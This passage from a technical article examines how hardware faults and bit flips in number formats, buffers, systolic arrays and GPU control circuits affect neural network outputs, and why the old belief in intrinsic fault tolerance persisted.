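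Piuri then asked which of these abstract faults a real chip would produce. In some analogue designs every neuron and connection has its own circuit, so a fault in one connection's circuit affects only that connection. Digital designs usually share circuits to save space. In one that Piuri analysed, each processing node does the work of a neuron and stores its weights, so a fault in the node's memory or multiplier amounts to a faulty neuron, which is the harmful kind of fault. A fault in the link that passes inputs along a layer is worse, because every neuron in the layer then receives wrong values. A different layout, which spreads each neuron's work along a row of cells, confines a fault to one neuron. How well a trained network tolerates faults could therefore depend on the chip it runs on. Piuri concluded that designers should find the critical parts by simulation and protect them with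 extra hardware.

### Why the belief survived

The belief persisted despite these results. In 2012 Temam was still proposing neural accelerators as chips that could tolerate defects, and *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (Kulakov et al., 2015) called intrinsic fault tolerance one of the most important features of artificial neural networks. Nobody seems to have documented why the earlier results had so little effect, so the explanations here are inferences, and some fit the evidence better than others.

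The early results might not apply to later networks because the early networks were so small. Segee's had about two hundred weights, while the image classifiers of the 2010s had millions. An engineer could reasonably expect larger networks to distribute the computation better, and Segee's radial basis function networks did become more fault-tolerant as they grew. But spare neurons gave no protection in Segee's networks of the ordinary kind, and Piuri's largest networks were not the most tolerant. There was reason to doubt that small networks were representative, but the early data didn't justify confidence that large ones would be safe.

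Differences between tasks probably helped as well. The worst results came from networks computing a sine, and the mildest from networks recognising patterns or recalling stored memories, which were closer to what most people wanted networks for. Someone who had read only about Hopfield memories could have cited a mathematical result in support of the claim. The word "tolerant" also made the claim easier to defend, because some authors meant that performance declines gradually on average and others that no single fault causes a failure. Phatak and Koren's networks were tolerant only in the first sense.

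The remaining explanation is that few safety-critical products contained neural networks, so nobody had to settle the matter. Some researchers did study it. *Quantitative Failure Models of Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Dzwonczyk, 1991), a master's thesis in aeronautics at MIT, modelled the probability that faulty weights make a classifier give the wrong answer. In 1992 NASA published a technical paper, *Fault tolerance of artificial neural networks with applications in critical systems* (Protzel, Palumbo and Arras). But studying a possible application is different from certifying a product that millions of people use. The later history fits this explanation. *Resilience of deep learning applications* (Bolchini, Cassano and Miele, 2024) attributes the great attention the subject now receives to the widespread use of machine learning in safety-critical and mission-critical systems. This is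 evidence of why interest rose, but only indirect evidence of why it had been low.

The older research continued in the meantime. Phatak was still contributing in 2005, as a co-author of *Investigating the fault tolerance of neural networks* (Tchernev, Mulvaney and Phatak, 2005), which builds on 1990s work about training with noise. Some deep learning research also still cited the early papers. *FAT* (2020), which proposes training networks to withstand hardware faults, cites three studies of fault tolerance in small networks, one from June 1990, alongside the 2017 study by Li and colleagues.

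### The studies of 2017 and the tools that followed

In 2017 several groups published studies of hardware faults in deep networks. That November, at the supercomputing conference SC, Li and colleagues reported that a single soft error in an accelerator can change a network's classification. The same week, Yannan Liu and colleagues presented *Fault Injection Attack on Deep Neural Network* at ICCAD, a chip design conference. Also that year, Fernando dos Santos, Paolo Rech and colleagues reported neutron-beam tests of graphics processors running object-detection networks. The first group was worried about car accidents, the second about attackers and the third about radiation, and they published in different research communities.

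Torres-Huitzil and Girau reviewed the field in *Fault and Error Tolerance in Neural Networks* (2017). Their starting point was that chips were becoming less reliable and that the growing number of defects was becoming a constraint on design, alongside energy.

Fault attacks soon became a separate line of research. *Towards an Agile Design Methodology for Efficient, Reliable, and Secure ML Systems* (2022) cites a practical fault attack from a 2018 security conference and a 2021 attack that flips a limited number of weight bits. Most other researchers needed to inject faults without building hardware or booking time at a particle beam, and software tools let them do so.

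Bolchini and colleagues sort these methods by how much information about the chip they use. At the application level, a tool corrupts weights or activations inside the program that runs the network. This needs no special hardware and can begin as soon as the network is trained, but the results are only as good as the assumptions about what errors a real chip would produce. At the hardware level, researchers flip bits in the registers of a GPU or in the configuration memory of an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange. This reproduces faults accurately and runs at full speed, but it requires specialist skills and usually comes late in a design, when changes are expensive. Cross-layer methods combine the two by measuring what faults do to a small part of the calculation on the real or simulated chip, then replaying those errors in software to see how they affect the whole network.

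The table lists some widely known tools, based on the descriptions by Bolchini and colleagues.

| Tool | What it corrupts | Knowledge of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Ares | Weights, activation functions and the state of neurons | None |
| PyTorchFI | Weights and neurons in convolutional layers | None |
| TensorFI+ | Outputs of layers, also during training | None |
| FIdelity | Weights and neurons | Follows the regular structure of custom accelerators |
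| CLASSES | Outputs of operations inside the network | Uses error patterns observed after injecting faults into the target chip |

Ares dates from 2018 and was popular enough that Bolchini and colleagues included it although their review starts in 2019.

The first three tools are convenient, but flipping one bit in one weight assumes that a fault changes only one number, which is one of the premises in dispute. If a real fault would have corrupted a whole row of activations, the experiment underestimates the harm, and repeating it thousands of times does not correct this. Oliver quotes a related warning from Rech's 2024 review that, as chips grow more complex, a fault can spread to several operations and its effect on the output is "highly unpredictable". Rech concludes that realistic reliability studies have to rest on experiments.

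Researchers still often cite the study by Li and colleagues. *RAPID-DNN* (October 2026), a paper on dividing networks among small devices so that they run reliably, is a recent example. Citations show that researchers consider the study relevant, but not whether they have confirmed its results. Li and colleagues tested only a handful of image classifiers, so most of the support for their conclusions has to come from later studies.

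### What a count of papers can show

Bolchini and colleagues provide the best documented count of papers. They searched two large databases for papers published between January 2019 and March 2024 and got 2,165 results. After removing clearly unrelated papers and adding others from reference lists and further searches, they had 242 to read. They judged 220 of these eligible and reported on 84. Of the 84, six were surveys or position papers and two were general tools, leaving 76 with new technical contributions to classify.

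The first number is a poor measure of the field's size. The search matched any paper that contained a word such as "reliable" or "robust", a term for machine learning and a word such as "fault". Bolchini and colleagues mention that many results were therefore papers such as those that use a neural network to find faults in power lines. At most about one result in nine was relevant. The 220 eligible papers are a better measure. They span 63 months, which works out to about 42 papers a year. That is a lot compared with the 1990s, when Emmerson and Damper complained that hardly anyone had studied the subject directly.

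Even that number depends on what Bolchini and colleagues chose to leave out. Their search excluded whole subject areas, including physics and energy, which may have removed some radiation experiments, since these often appear in nuclear science journals. Rech's review, *Artificial Neural Networks for Space and Safety-Critical Applications* (2024), is in such a journal. They also excluded studies that consider only faults in weights stored in memory that error-correcting codes typically protect, and papers superseded by a more complete publication.

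Growth in the number of papers on hardware faults would also need to be compared with the growth of deep learning as a whole. If papers on faults tripled while papers on deep learning increased fivefold, the subject would have grown but shrunk as a share of the field. Only the share could show that researchers had become more worried about faults relative to their other work. Reviews are a rough sign that a subject is maturing, and at least three came out in 2024: one by Rech, one by Bolchini and colleagues, and a survey of assessment methods that forms part of Ahmadilivani's doctoral thesis, *Assessment and Enhancement of Hardware Reliability for Deep Neural Networks* (2025).

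A count also can't show what the papers concluded. A proposal to save energy by relying on a network's tolerance of errors would count the same as a demonstration that one flipped bit causes a crash. The studies that Bolchini and colleagues summarise have conflicting findings. One reports that pruned networks may be more resilient because they are smaller and faster, and another that pruning makes no difference. One finds that reducing numbers to 8 bits can lower resilience, while another finds that lower precision greatly increases it.

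The evidence is also concentrated on certain networks and faults. Most of the studies in the review by Bolchini and colleagues concern convolutional networks that process images, including very small ones such as LeNet, a digit recogniser from the 1990s. The fault studied most often is a single flipped bit, and permanent stuck-at faults are less common. Nearly all the analyses inject errors instead of waiting for natural ones. Most use GPUs or custom accelerators, and only a few use ordinary processors. Ahmadilivani devotes two chapters to convolutional networks and one to LSTMs, an older design for sequences such as speech or movement data. Bolchini and colleagues excluded work specific to vision transformers, which share their basic design with today's language models, so their totals are a poor guide to how much research exists on the networks that most people now use.

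## How much one flipped bit changes a number

The argument from redundancy assumes that a fault changes a number by a limited amount. Whether this is true depends on the number format, the rule by which a chip reads a pattern of 0s and 1s as a value. Flipping one bit of an 8-bit integer changes its value by at most 128. In the 32-bit format common in training, flipping one particular bit can turn 0.5 into a number with 39 digits.

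### Integers

From right to left, the bits of a signed 8-bit integer have place values of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and −128. The number 3 is 00000011, because 2 + 1 = 3. If a particle flips the leftmost bit, the number becomes 10000011, which is −128 + 3 = −125. A flip adds or subtracts the bit's place value, so no other single flip changes the number more.

Networks need fractions, so the software also stores a scale, which is the value of one unit. Quantisation is the conversion of weights to such integers. With a scale of 1/128, the integer 3 stands for about 0.02 and −125 for about −0.98, so a flip that turns 3 into −125 moves the weight by 1. If a layer's weights run from −10 to 10, one unit is worth about 0.08 and the same flip moves the weight by 10. A flip can move a number by at most half the range of the format, but that is enough to make a weight near zero one of the largest in its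 layer.

### Floating-point numbers

A floating-point number works like scientific notation, which writes 4,500 as 4.5 × 10³. The 32-bit version, FP32, has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits:

value = (−1)^S × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + M / 2²³)

S is the sign bit, and E and M are the exponent and mantissa bits read as whole numbers. For 0.5, S is 0, E is 126 and M is 0, because 2^(126 − 127) = 0.5. In binary, 126 is 01111110. Flipping the first of these bits raises E by 128 to 254, which changes the number from 0.5 to 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the last bit of the mantissa instead changes 0.5 by only about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

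| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.50000006 |

Flipping exponent bit k, counting from 0 at the right, multiplies or divides the number by 2^(2^k), a formula that *V-ABFT* (2026) gives for a related format. For the eight exponent bits, the factors are 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, and roughly 4 × 10⁹, 2 × 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10³⁸.

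The direction of the flip matters as much as its position. Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number, while flipping it from 1 to 0 divides it. Dividing a weight of 0.5 changes it by less than 0.5 however large the divisor, so at worst the network loses the weight, as it would in pruning. Multiplying the weight can change it by far more.

Any FP32 number with magnitude below 2 has a 0 as its highest exponent bit, and it stays below 2 as long as that bit stays 0. So only one of its 32 bits can make it large. An exact zero is an exception, because flipping that bit only turns it into 2. In larger numbers, such as 200, the highest exponent bit is already 1, and flipping it gives a number close to zero. But the next exponent bit of 200 is 0, and flipping that one gives about 4 × 10²¹.

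Some flips turn a number into infinity or NaN ("not a number", which marks an undefined result). *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) examines these flips in a network that labels every pixel of a road scene. The network's most sensitive parameters, which rescale the values inside a layer, lie between 0.1 and 2. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns parameters below 1 into huge numbers, 1 into infinity, and those between 1 and 2 into NaN. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so the NaN spreads through the network and ruins the whole output.

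### Shorter formats in current use

Storing numbers in fewer bits saves memory and energy. In *LLM-PRISM*, a study of faults during language model training, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) call FP16, BF16 and FP8 the de facto low-precision standards. BF16 is FP32 with the last 16 mantissa bits cut off, so it keeps the full range. FP16 has a shorter exponent and a longer mantissa than BF16. FP8 comes in two versions, E4M3 and E5M2, named after their numbers of exponent and mantissa bits. The table shows how a flipped bit changes 0.5 in each format, assuming a scale of 1/128 for the integer format, INT8.

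| Format | Exponent and mantissa bits | Largest value | 0.5 after the worst flip | Change from flipping the lowest bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 and 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000006 |
| BF16 | 8 and 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 0.004 |
| FP16 | 5 and 10 | 65,504 | 32,768 | 0.0005 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 and 2 | 57,344 | 32,768 | 0.125 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 and 3 | 448 | 128 | 0.0625 |
| INT8 | none | 0.99 | −0.5 | 0.008 |

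A shorter exponent limits how much a flipped bit can change a number, but a shorter format alone does not. BF16 has half as many bits as FP32 but the same 8-bit exponent, so its worst flip is just as bad. Shorter formats also have fewer harmless bits, so a random flip is more likely to hit the dangerous one. For a value below 2, that is the highest exponent bit, which is one of 32 bits in FP32, one of 16 in BF16 and FP16, and one of eight in FP8.

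The effect of a flipped bit also depends on how an implementation handles overflow. According to *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats, E4M3 has no infinity, and the standard lets designers choose what happens to a result above 448. Some implementations cap it at 448 and others return NaN, so the same oversized result could pass as an ordinary number on one chip and ruin the output on another.

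### The 2017 experiment

Li and colleagues varied the number format in what they believed was the first study of how soft errors spread through deep networks. They tested ConvNet, which sorts images into ten classes, and three larger networks, AlexNet, CaffeNet and NiN, which sort them into a thousand. They ran each network in six formats, three floating-point (64, 32 and 16 bits) and three fixed-point. A fixed-point number is an integer with a binary point at a set place. One 32-bit fixed-point format had 21 bits before the point and 10 after it, for a range of about ±2.1 million. Another had 5 bits before the point and 26 after it, for a range of ±32. The third had 16 bits and the same ±32 range.

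Li and colleagues simulated single-bit flips in the latches of the multiply-accumulate units. They had no access to the detailed designs of real accelerators, so they modified a software simulator. They matched each line of its code to the hardware that would execute it and corrupted the value there. They injected 3,000 random faults per latch, one per run of the network, and mainly counted how often the top-ranked class changed.

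In AlexNet, 7.19% of faults changed the prediction in the wide fixed-point format, compared with 0.38% in FP32. The narrow 32-bit format had the lowest rate, roughly 0.03%, which is about 240 times lower than the wide format's. The error bars for the three larger networks were at most 0.13 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap between the wide format and the others. The benefit of moving from FP32 to FP16 varied more between networks. Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that the move cut the rate from 1.62% to 0.28% in NiN but only from 0.38% to 0.32% in AlexNet.

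Li and colleagues found that in the floating-point formats, only flips in the high exponent bits were likely to change a prediction, and flips from 0 to 1 were more harmful than flips from 1 to 0. They explain that correct values cluster around zero, so a flipped sign or mantissa bit leaves a number close to where it was. In CaffeNet, flipping the 30th bit changed the prediction 26.65% of the time in the wider of the two 32-bit fixed-point formats and 0.22% of the time in the narrower one. The circuit and the fault are the same, but each bit is worth 65,536 times as much in the wider format because its binary point is 16 places further to the right.

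FP32 probably did better than the wide fixed-point format because it has fewer dangerous bits, even though its range is vastly larger. In fault-free runs, AlexNet's values stay between about −692 and 663. Eleven bits of the wide fixed-point format are each worth 1,024 or more, so about a third of all flips push a value far outside this range. In FP32, a value below 2 has only one bit whose flip does this.

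Li and colleagues also found that, in AlexNet using FP16, 80% of the corrupted values that changed a prediction lay outside the range the layer produces without faults, compared with only 9.67% of those that did no harm. This supports the link between large errors and wrong predictions.

A narrow format with a range of ±32 can't hold AlexNet's largest values, so the simulator cut them off at the limit. Because the experiment compared faulty runs with fault-free ones, it would not reveal any accuracy lost to this clipping. Switching from the wide to the narrow 32-bit format lowered AlexNet's estimated failure rate in the arithmetic units by a factor of about 200, but ConvNet's by less than a third. Li and colleagues attribute ConvNet's smaller improvement to its few layers and classes, which let even a small error change the ranking of the classes.

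Li and colleagues left out control logic because the host processor does most of an accelerator's scheduling. They left out combinational logic, the gates between the latches, because earlier work had found it much less sensitive to soft errors. They also excluded main memory, the buses that carry data and the host processor itself. Leaving out control logic is hard to justify for a chip like Arm's Ethos-U55, which has its own central controller, and a fault there may not resemble a flipped bit in one number. The odds of 7.19% and 0.38% therefore apply only to a flip in an arithmetic latch.

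### The same pattern in newer models

The same arithmetic applies beyond image classifiers, and recent experiments have found the same pattern in language models and image generators. Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, tested 16 models at the chipmaker AMD. They flipped one bit position at a time in every value of the targeted part of the network. Even then, flipping any one of the lowest 6 bits in FP16, the lowest 4 in BF16 or the lowest 15 in FP32 made almost no difference to the output. Since a real particle strike would usually corrupt far fewer values, this is strong evidence that flips in the low bits are harmless.

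The damage rises steeply for higher exponent bits. Mubarik and colleagues measured the perplexity of the language model Llama-3 8B with and without faults. Perplexity is lower the better a model predicts text, and without faults it was 6.64. Flipping the lowest exponent bit in 1% of the targeted FP16 values, which doubles or halves each value, raised it to 6.81. Flipping the next bit instead, which multiplies or divides each value by 4, gave 7.01, and flipping the third, which does so by 16, gave 98.6. Because so many values were corrupted at once, these figures show which bits matter but not what a single fault would do.

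Mubarik and colleagues also simulated permanent faults by fixing a bit at 0 or 1. Fixing the lowest FP16 exponent bit at 1 in 5% of values raised perplexity thirtyfold, whereas fixing it at 0 was harmless. Li and colleagues had found the sign bit unimportant, but fixing it at 0 could raise perplexity more than 1,500-fold. The faults were in attention scores, which determine how much a language model draws on each earlier word. Most of these scores are negative or close to zero, and fixing the sign bit at 0 made all of them positive.

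Tests on an image generator bear on the argument that networks which tolerate noise should also tolerate faults. Flipped bits reduced image quality by 28 to 40 decibels more than ordinary random noise of the same variance, which means a squared error roughly 600 to 10,000 times larger. Random noise changes every value a little, while flipped bits leave most values almost intact and change a few enormously.

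In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one bit per run in the activations of three language models. They found that in FP16, only flips in the highest exponent bit were catastrophic. On a set of yes-or-no questions, Microsoft's Phi model scored 62.79% when that bit flipped and between 80.46% and 92.89% when any other bit did. The model's fault-free score in the main experiments was 84%, so the differences among the other bits are probably mostly noise.

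Huang and colleagues found that models recovered best with quantised integers, followed by FP16, FP32 and BF16. BF16 comes last because half of its bits belong to the exponent, compared with a quarter in FP32. *Not All Faults Are Equal* (2026) injects faults into the arithmetic units of an open-source processor and reports a similar pattern for matrix multiplication. Errors were largest in FP32, much smaller in FP16 than in FP32 or BF16, and smallest in FP8. These are errors in the matrix products, so they don't directly measure the effect on predictions.

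### Where quantisation does not help

Low precision can offer some protection because it narrows the range of possible values, but it also reduces the margin for tolerable errors, as Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*. A network that steers a small robot shows both effects. Gracia-Morán, Ruiz and colleagues (2025) built it with three sensor inputs and five hidden neurons for *Dependability analysis of neural networks implemented in Arduino*. They flipped every bit of every weight in turn, and counted how often an output changed and how often it changed by more than 5%. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures.

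| Format | Flips that changed an output | Flips that changed an output by more than 5% | Equivalent number of harmful bits per 100 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 6.2% | 0.6% | 18 |
| BF16 | 10.2% | 1.2% | 19 |
| INT8 | 2.6% | 1.9% | 15 |

INT8 looks best in the first column and worst in the second because its flips rarely changed an output, but most of the changes they did cause were larger than 5%. Gracia-Morán and colleagues argue that the shorter formats are still more robust overall because they occupy less memory, so particles are less likely to hit them. The last column accounts for memory size, and there the three formats are close. The 5% threshold counts modest and absurdly large changes alike, so these results don't reflect INT8's advantage of ruling out the absurdly large ones. Results from a network this small are also weak evidence about large networks.

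An 8-bit network also contains longer numbers. The quantised road-scene network of Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues has 8-bit weights and activations, but its biases, the constants added to each weighted sum, have 32 bits because networks are more sensitive to changes in them. The weighted sums also need more than 8 bits. If weights and activations come in steps of 1/128, their products come in steps of 1/16,384, and flipping the highest bit of a 32-bit sum changes it by 131,072. Converting the sum back to 8 bits limits the error, but the next layer may still receive the most extreme value the 8-bit format allows.

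Which format is safest also depends on whether crashes count as failures. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi and colleagues trained small language models from scratch thousands of times while simulating a permanent defect in one graphics processor. For the smaller of their two models, 11.0% of FP16 runs finished but produced a measurably changed model, compared with 6.3% in BF16 and 0.5% in FP8. Crashes rose from 16.7% of runs in FP16 to 26.9% in BF16 and 41.9% in FP8. FP8 therefore had the least silent corruption but also the fewest runs that finished unharmed.

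BF16 did better than FP16 on silent corruption here, whereas Huang and colleagues ranked it lower. The results don't directly contradict each other, because the experiments differ in almost every respect, including that one involved permanent faults during training and the other transient faults during inference. Tyagi and colleagues attribute the extra crashes to the narrower range of the lower-precision formats. That could explain the FP8 result but not the BF16 one, because BF16 has a far wider range than FP16.

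Newer chips, including NVIDIA's Blackwell processors, also support formats in which a block of numbers shares one exponent. In *From Characterization to Microarchitecture*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) injected faults into an accelerator that uses such a format and concluded that the format offers no inherent resilience. All the language models they tested failed completely once the rate exceeded one fault per hundred million bits in each run, or ten faults in a system with a billion bits.

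One weakness of sharing an exponent across a block of numbers is that flipping a mantissa bit can change a value by much more. In an ordinary floating-point number, the mantissa starts with an implied 1, so flipping one of its bits changes the value by at most half. With a shared exponent, the mantissas of smaller numbers have to start with zeros. If the largest number in a block is 1 and another is 0.001, flipping the first zero of the smaller one turns it into about 1.001, while the worst mantissa flip in FP32 would turn it into about 0.0015.

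The other weakness is the shared exponent, since one flip there rescales the whole block. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) describes two 4-bit formats of this kind, MXFP4 and NVFP4. In both, a flip in an individual number has a limited effect because none can exceed 6 before scaling. But in MXFP4, every 32 numbers share an 8-bit scale that works like the exponent of FP32, so flipping its highest bit can multiply all 32 by about 3 × 10³⁸. NVFP4 uses an E4M3 scale for every 16 numbers, so flipping one of the scale's exponent bits changes them by a factor of at most 256. NVFP4 also has one FP32 scale for the entire array of weights or activations, and flipping that scale's highest exponent bit can make every nonzero number in the array enormous.

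## How one fault can corrupt many values

The argument from redundancy also depends on a fault corrupting only one number, or a few. But an accelerator has far fewer multipliers than a network has weights, so it uses the same multipliers, buffers and controllers for thousands of neurons in turn. Piuri pointed out in 2001 that when neurons share a digital chip's circuits in this way, one physical fault can cause several errors in the network.

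In *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018) tested a speech-recognition network with about 12 million weights on a simulated accelerator with 65,536 multiply-accumulate units. Each unit therefore handles about 184 weights for each input.

### A wrong weight in a buffer

Suppose a particle flips a bit in one of the weights of ConvNet's first layer. ConvNet's images measure 32 by 32 pixels, so the chip applies the grid containing that weight at roughly a thousand positions. If it reads the weight from the corrupted buffer every time, the flipped bit causes errors in about a thousand weighted sums. A flipped bit in a latch inside a multiplier would usually corrupt only one product, because the next calculation overwrites the latch.

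In 2017, Li and colleagues compared faults in buffers with faults in arithmetic latches. For buffers, they simulated Eyeriss, a research accelerator that reuses weights, image data and partly finished sums. When AlexNet ran in a 16-bit fixed-point format, a bit flip in the small weight buffers beside the arithmetic units changed the prediction 3.17% of the time. Their failure rates for arithmetic latches imply that a flip there changed it less than 0.1% of the time in the same format. The format can only hold numbers between about −32 and 32, so very large values can't explain the gap, and reuse is the most likely cause. In ConvNet, which has few layers and classes, a flip in a weight buffer changed the prediction 66% of the time.

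The chip reuses the contents of some buffers more widely than others. A wrong value in one of Eyeriss's image registers affects a single row of a layer's output, and a wrong partial sum affects only the next addition. Bit flips changed AlexNet's prediction 0.00% of the time in the image registers and 0.06% of the time in the partial-sum registers.

### A small matrix multiplication

Chips usually compute a layer as a matrix multiplication. In the example below, each row of inputs comes from one patch of an image, and each column of weights belongs to one filter, which detects one visual feature. Each result is the sum of the products of one row of inputs and one column of weights. The first is 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 5.

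| Inputs | Weights | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 1 | 1, 0, 2 | 5, 3, 5 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 1 | 5, 3, 9 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 4, 2, 6 |

Many accelerators, including Google's Tensor Processing Units, do this with a systolic array, a grid of units that pass data to their neighbours. In the most common arrangement, the chip loads one weight into each unit, where it stays during the computation. A three-by-three array would hold the nine weights in the positions shown in the table. The inputs then move through the grid from left to right. Each unit multiplies its weight by the passing input, adds the product to the partial sum from the unit above and passes the new sum to the unit below. The finished sums leave at the bottom of each column.

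Suppose the multiplier in the central unit has a defect, and the bit worth 8 in its output is stuck at 1. The unit's weight is 1 and the inputs passing through it are 2, 1 and 1, so the correct products are 2, 1 and 1. The multiplier returns 10, 9 and 9 instead, and all three results in the middle column are too high by 8. With a thousand patches, the same defect could corrupt a thousand results, because every sum in that column passes through the central unit.

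The next table shows how other faults affect the same multiplication, with the wrong results in bold.

| Fault | First row | Second row | Third row |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 3, 5 | 5, 3, 9 | 4, 2, 6 |
| Central multiplier returns 10 instead of 2, once | 5, **11**, 5 | 5, 3, 9 | 4, 2, 6 |
| Central multiplier has its 8-bit stuck at 1 | 5, **11**, 5 | 5, **11**, 9 | 4, **10**, 6 |
| Central weight is 9 instead of 1 | 5, **19**, 5 | 5, **11**, 9 | 4, **10**, 6 |
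| The 2 in the first row of inputs is 10 in the buffer | **21**, **11**, **13** | 5, 3, 9 | 4, 2, 6 |
| Link from the left unit to the central unit has its 8-bit stuck at 1 | 5, **11**, **13** | 5, **11**, **17** | 4, **10**, **14** |
| Scheduler skips a two-by-two block | **0**, **0**, 5 | **0**, **0**, 9 | 4, 2, 6 |

The "8-bit" here is the bit worth 8. A wrong input can corrupt at most one row of results, and a wrong weight at most one column. *FT-CNN* (2020) uses this rule to check convolutions. When a weight is wrong, the error in each result is the error in the weight times the input (Venkatasubramanian, Wan and Cadambe, *FLARE*, 2026). Here the weight is too high by 8 and the inputs are 2, 1 and 1, so the results are too high by 16, 8 and 8. A defective link does more damage because every unit to its right receives the wrong input.

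Real weight matrices are usually larger than the array, so the chip cuts them into tiles and processes one tile after another. The speech network has layers with 2,000 inputs and 2,000 neurons. On a 256-by-256 array, one unit handles up to 64 of the weights in such a layer. If that unit is faulty, it can add eight wrong products to each of as many as eight neurons. The next layer runs on the same array, so the same fault can corrupt its values too.

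Zhang and colleagues assign each output channel of a convolutional layer to a different column of the array. A channel holds one filter's results for the whole image, so a faulty unit can affect that channel at every position. Which values are corrupted depends on how the chip schedules the work. *FAT* models one case in which a whole channel is stuck at a fixed value and another in which a single pixel is stuck in all channels.

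A permanent fault does no harm when the stuck bit already has the right value. *High-level Modeling of Manufacturing Faults in Deep Neural Network Accelerators* points out that a fault also has no effect if it lies outside the part of the array that a layer uses. For instance, a final layer with ten neurons needs only ten of the 256 columns.

### Networks on defective arrays

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a manufacturer could ignore a few defective units and rely on the network's resilience. They simulated a 256-by-256 array at the level of individual logic gates and held points inside the multiply-accumulate units at 0 or 1. With four faulty units out of 65,536, the speech network's accuracy fell from 74.13% to 39.69%. The faults often affected the high bits of a unit's output, and the final layer's values became much too large.

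The same study also compared missing weights with wrong ones. When Zhang and colleagues bypassed the faulty units, so that their weights contributed nothing, the speech network lost almost no accuracy even with a quarter of the array, about 16,000 units, out of action. Without bypassing, it could not tolerate wrong numbers from just four units. AlexNet lost more accuracy with bypassing and needed retraining to recover most of it.

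Zhang and colleagues contrast permanent defects with soft errors, which they say have little effect on overall accuracy even at high rates. After a soft error, the network may correct its mistake on the next camera image, but on a defective chip that image passes through the same broken unit.

Later results show less harm from many individual defects. In *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults*, Ait Alama, Sakpal and colleagues (2024) held one bit at a time at a constant value in a link or weight register. They tested four image classifiers on arrays from 8 by 8 to 256 by 256. Mantissa faults mostly increased the error rate by less than 1% in relative terms, except in the links that carry partial sums downwards. Exponent bits stuck at 0 also did little harm in most cases. Exponent bits stuck at 1 did the most damage, as floating-point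 arithmetic would suggest.

Ait Alama and colleagues placed a single fault in a known bit of a floating-point number, while Zhang and colleagues broke gates inside several arithmetic units, where a defect can disturb more than one bit. Both found that the harm depends largely on the size of the wrong values. A fault that reaches thousands of results can be harmless if it changes each of them only slightly.

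### Schedulers and tensor cores

A graphics processor also cuts a large matrix multiplication into tiles, but it distributes them among multiprocessors, groups of arithmetic units with their own schedulers. A thread is a small stream of instructions that computes part of the output. NVIDIA's chips run threads in warps, groups of 32 that execute the same instruction together. Many newer chips also have tensor cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers with a single instruction.

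Gnad and colleagues summarise simulations in which faulty tensor cores produced both single wrong values and larger patterns of errors in the output matrix. Each core computes many fragments of the same multiplication, so its errors can recur across the matrix. The simulations covered a GPU with 28 tensor cores and one with four, each under two scheduling policies, and the error pattern changed with both the number of cores and the policy. If the scheduler shares the work evenly, a single faulty core computes about 4% of the fragments on the first GPU and 25% on the second.

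In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues explain how a scheduling fault produces a block of errors. If a thread goes to the wrong multiprocessor, or some threads fail to synchronise, the multiprocessor's whole share of the output is likely to be wrong. They saw such blocks, as well as single errors and lines of errors, when they exposed GPUs to a neutron beam.

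The control circuits that cause these patterns can be very small. In *Understanding the Effects of Permanent Faults in GPU's Parallelism Management and Control*, Guerrero-Balaguera, Rodriguez Condia and colleagues (2023) simulated defects in a GPU's scheduler, instruction fetch unit and decoder. The decoder takes up only about 7% as much area as one 32-bit arithmetic unit, but every instruction passes through it. A defect in these circuits can make a thread use the wrong operation or stored value, or do another thread's work instead of its own, which leaves a result missing. Six of the 13 types of error they identified affect all the threads in a warp.

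Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues then reproduced these errors in software on a modern GPU. Across 15 programs, including two neural networks, an average of 84.2% of the errors caused a wrong output or a crash. For the networks, the rate was close to 100% for most types of error. They counted any difference from the correct output as wrong, so these figures don't measure how often a prediction changed. The circuit model is also based on an old GPU design, which may affect how common each type of error is.

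NVIDIA researchers and their colleagues have since run similar tests on a current design, reported in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang et al., 2026). They used more than three million simulator hours to inject permanent faults into a model of a data-centre GPU with two multiprocessors. They ran 63 small test programs, mostly additions, multiplications and matrix products. About 25,000 runs ended in silent corruption, with an average of about 24,000 wrong values each, though the outputs varied enormously in size. Faults in control circuits often corrupted between 20% and 75% of a multiprocessor's output.

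The wrong values also recurred at regular intervals in memory, at every second, fourth, eighth or sixteenth position, depending on the circuit and the number format. Tung and colleagues suggest that this happens because the GPU groups threads and data, so many outputs depend on the same circuit.

These results weaken a common reason for leaving control circuits out of experiments, which is that they take up an insignificant part of the chip. Zhang and colleagues ignored them for this reason. A circuit's area is a fair guide to how often faults strike it, but not to how much damage each fault does. Similarly, Tyagi and colleagues found that soft errors in Arm's Ethos-U55 were generally more likely to cause a wrong prediction when they struck the circuits that direct the flow of data and decode the weights than when they struck elsewhere. Arithmetic units still matter because they fill most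 of a GPU and therefore suffer most of the faults.

### Why single-value injection can mislead

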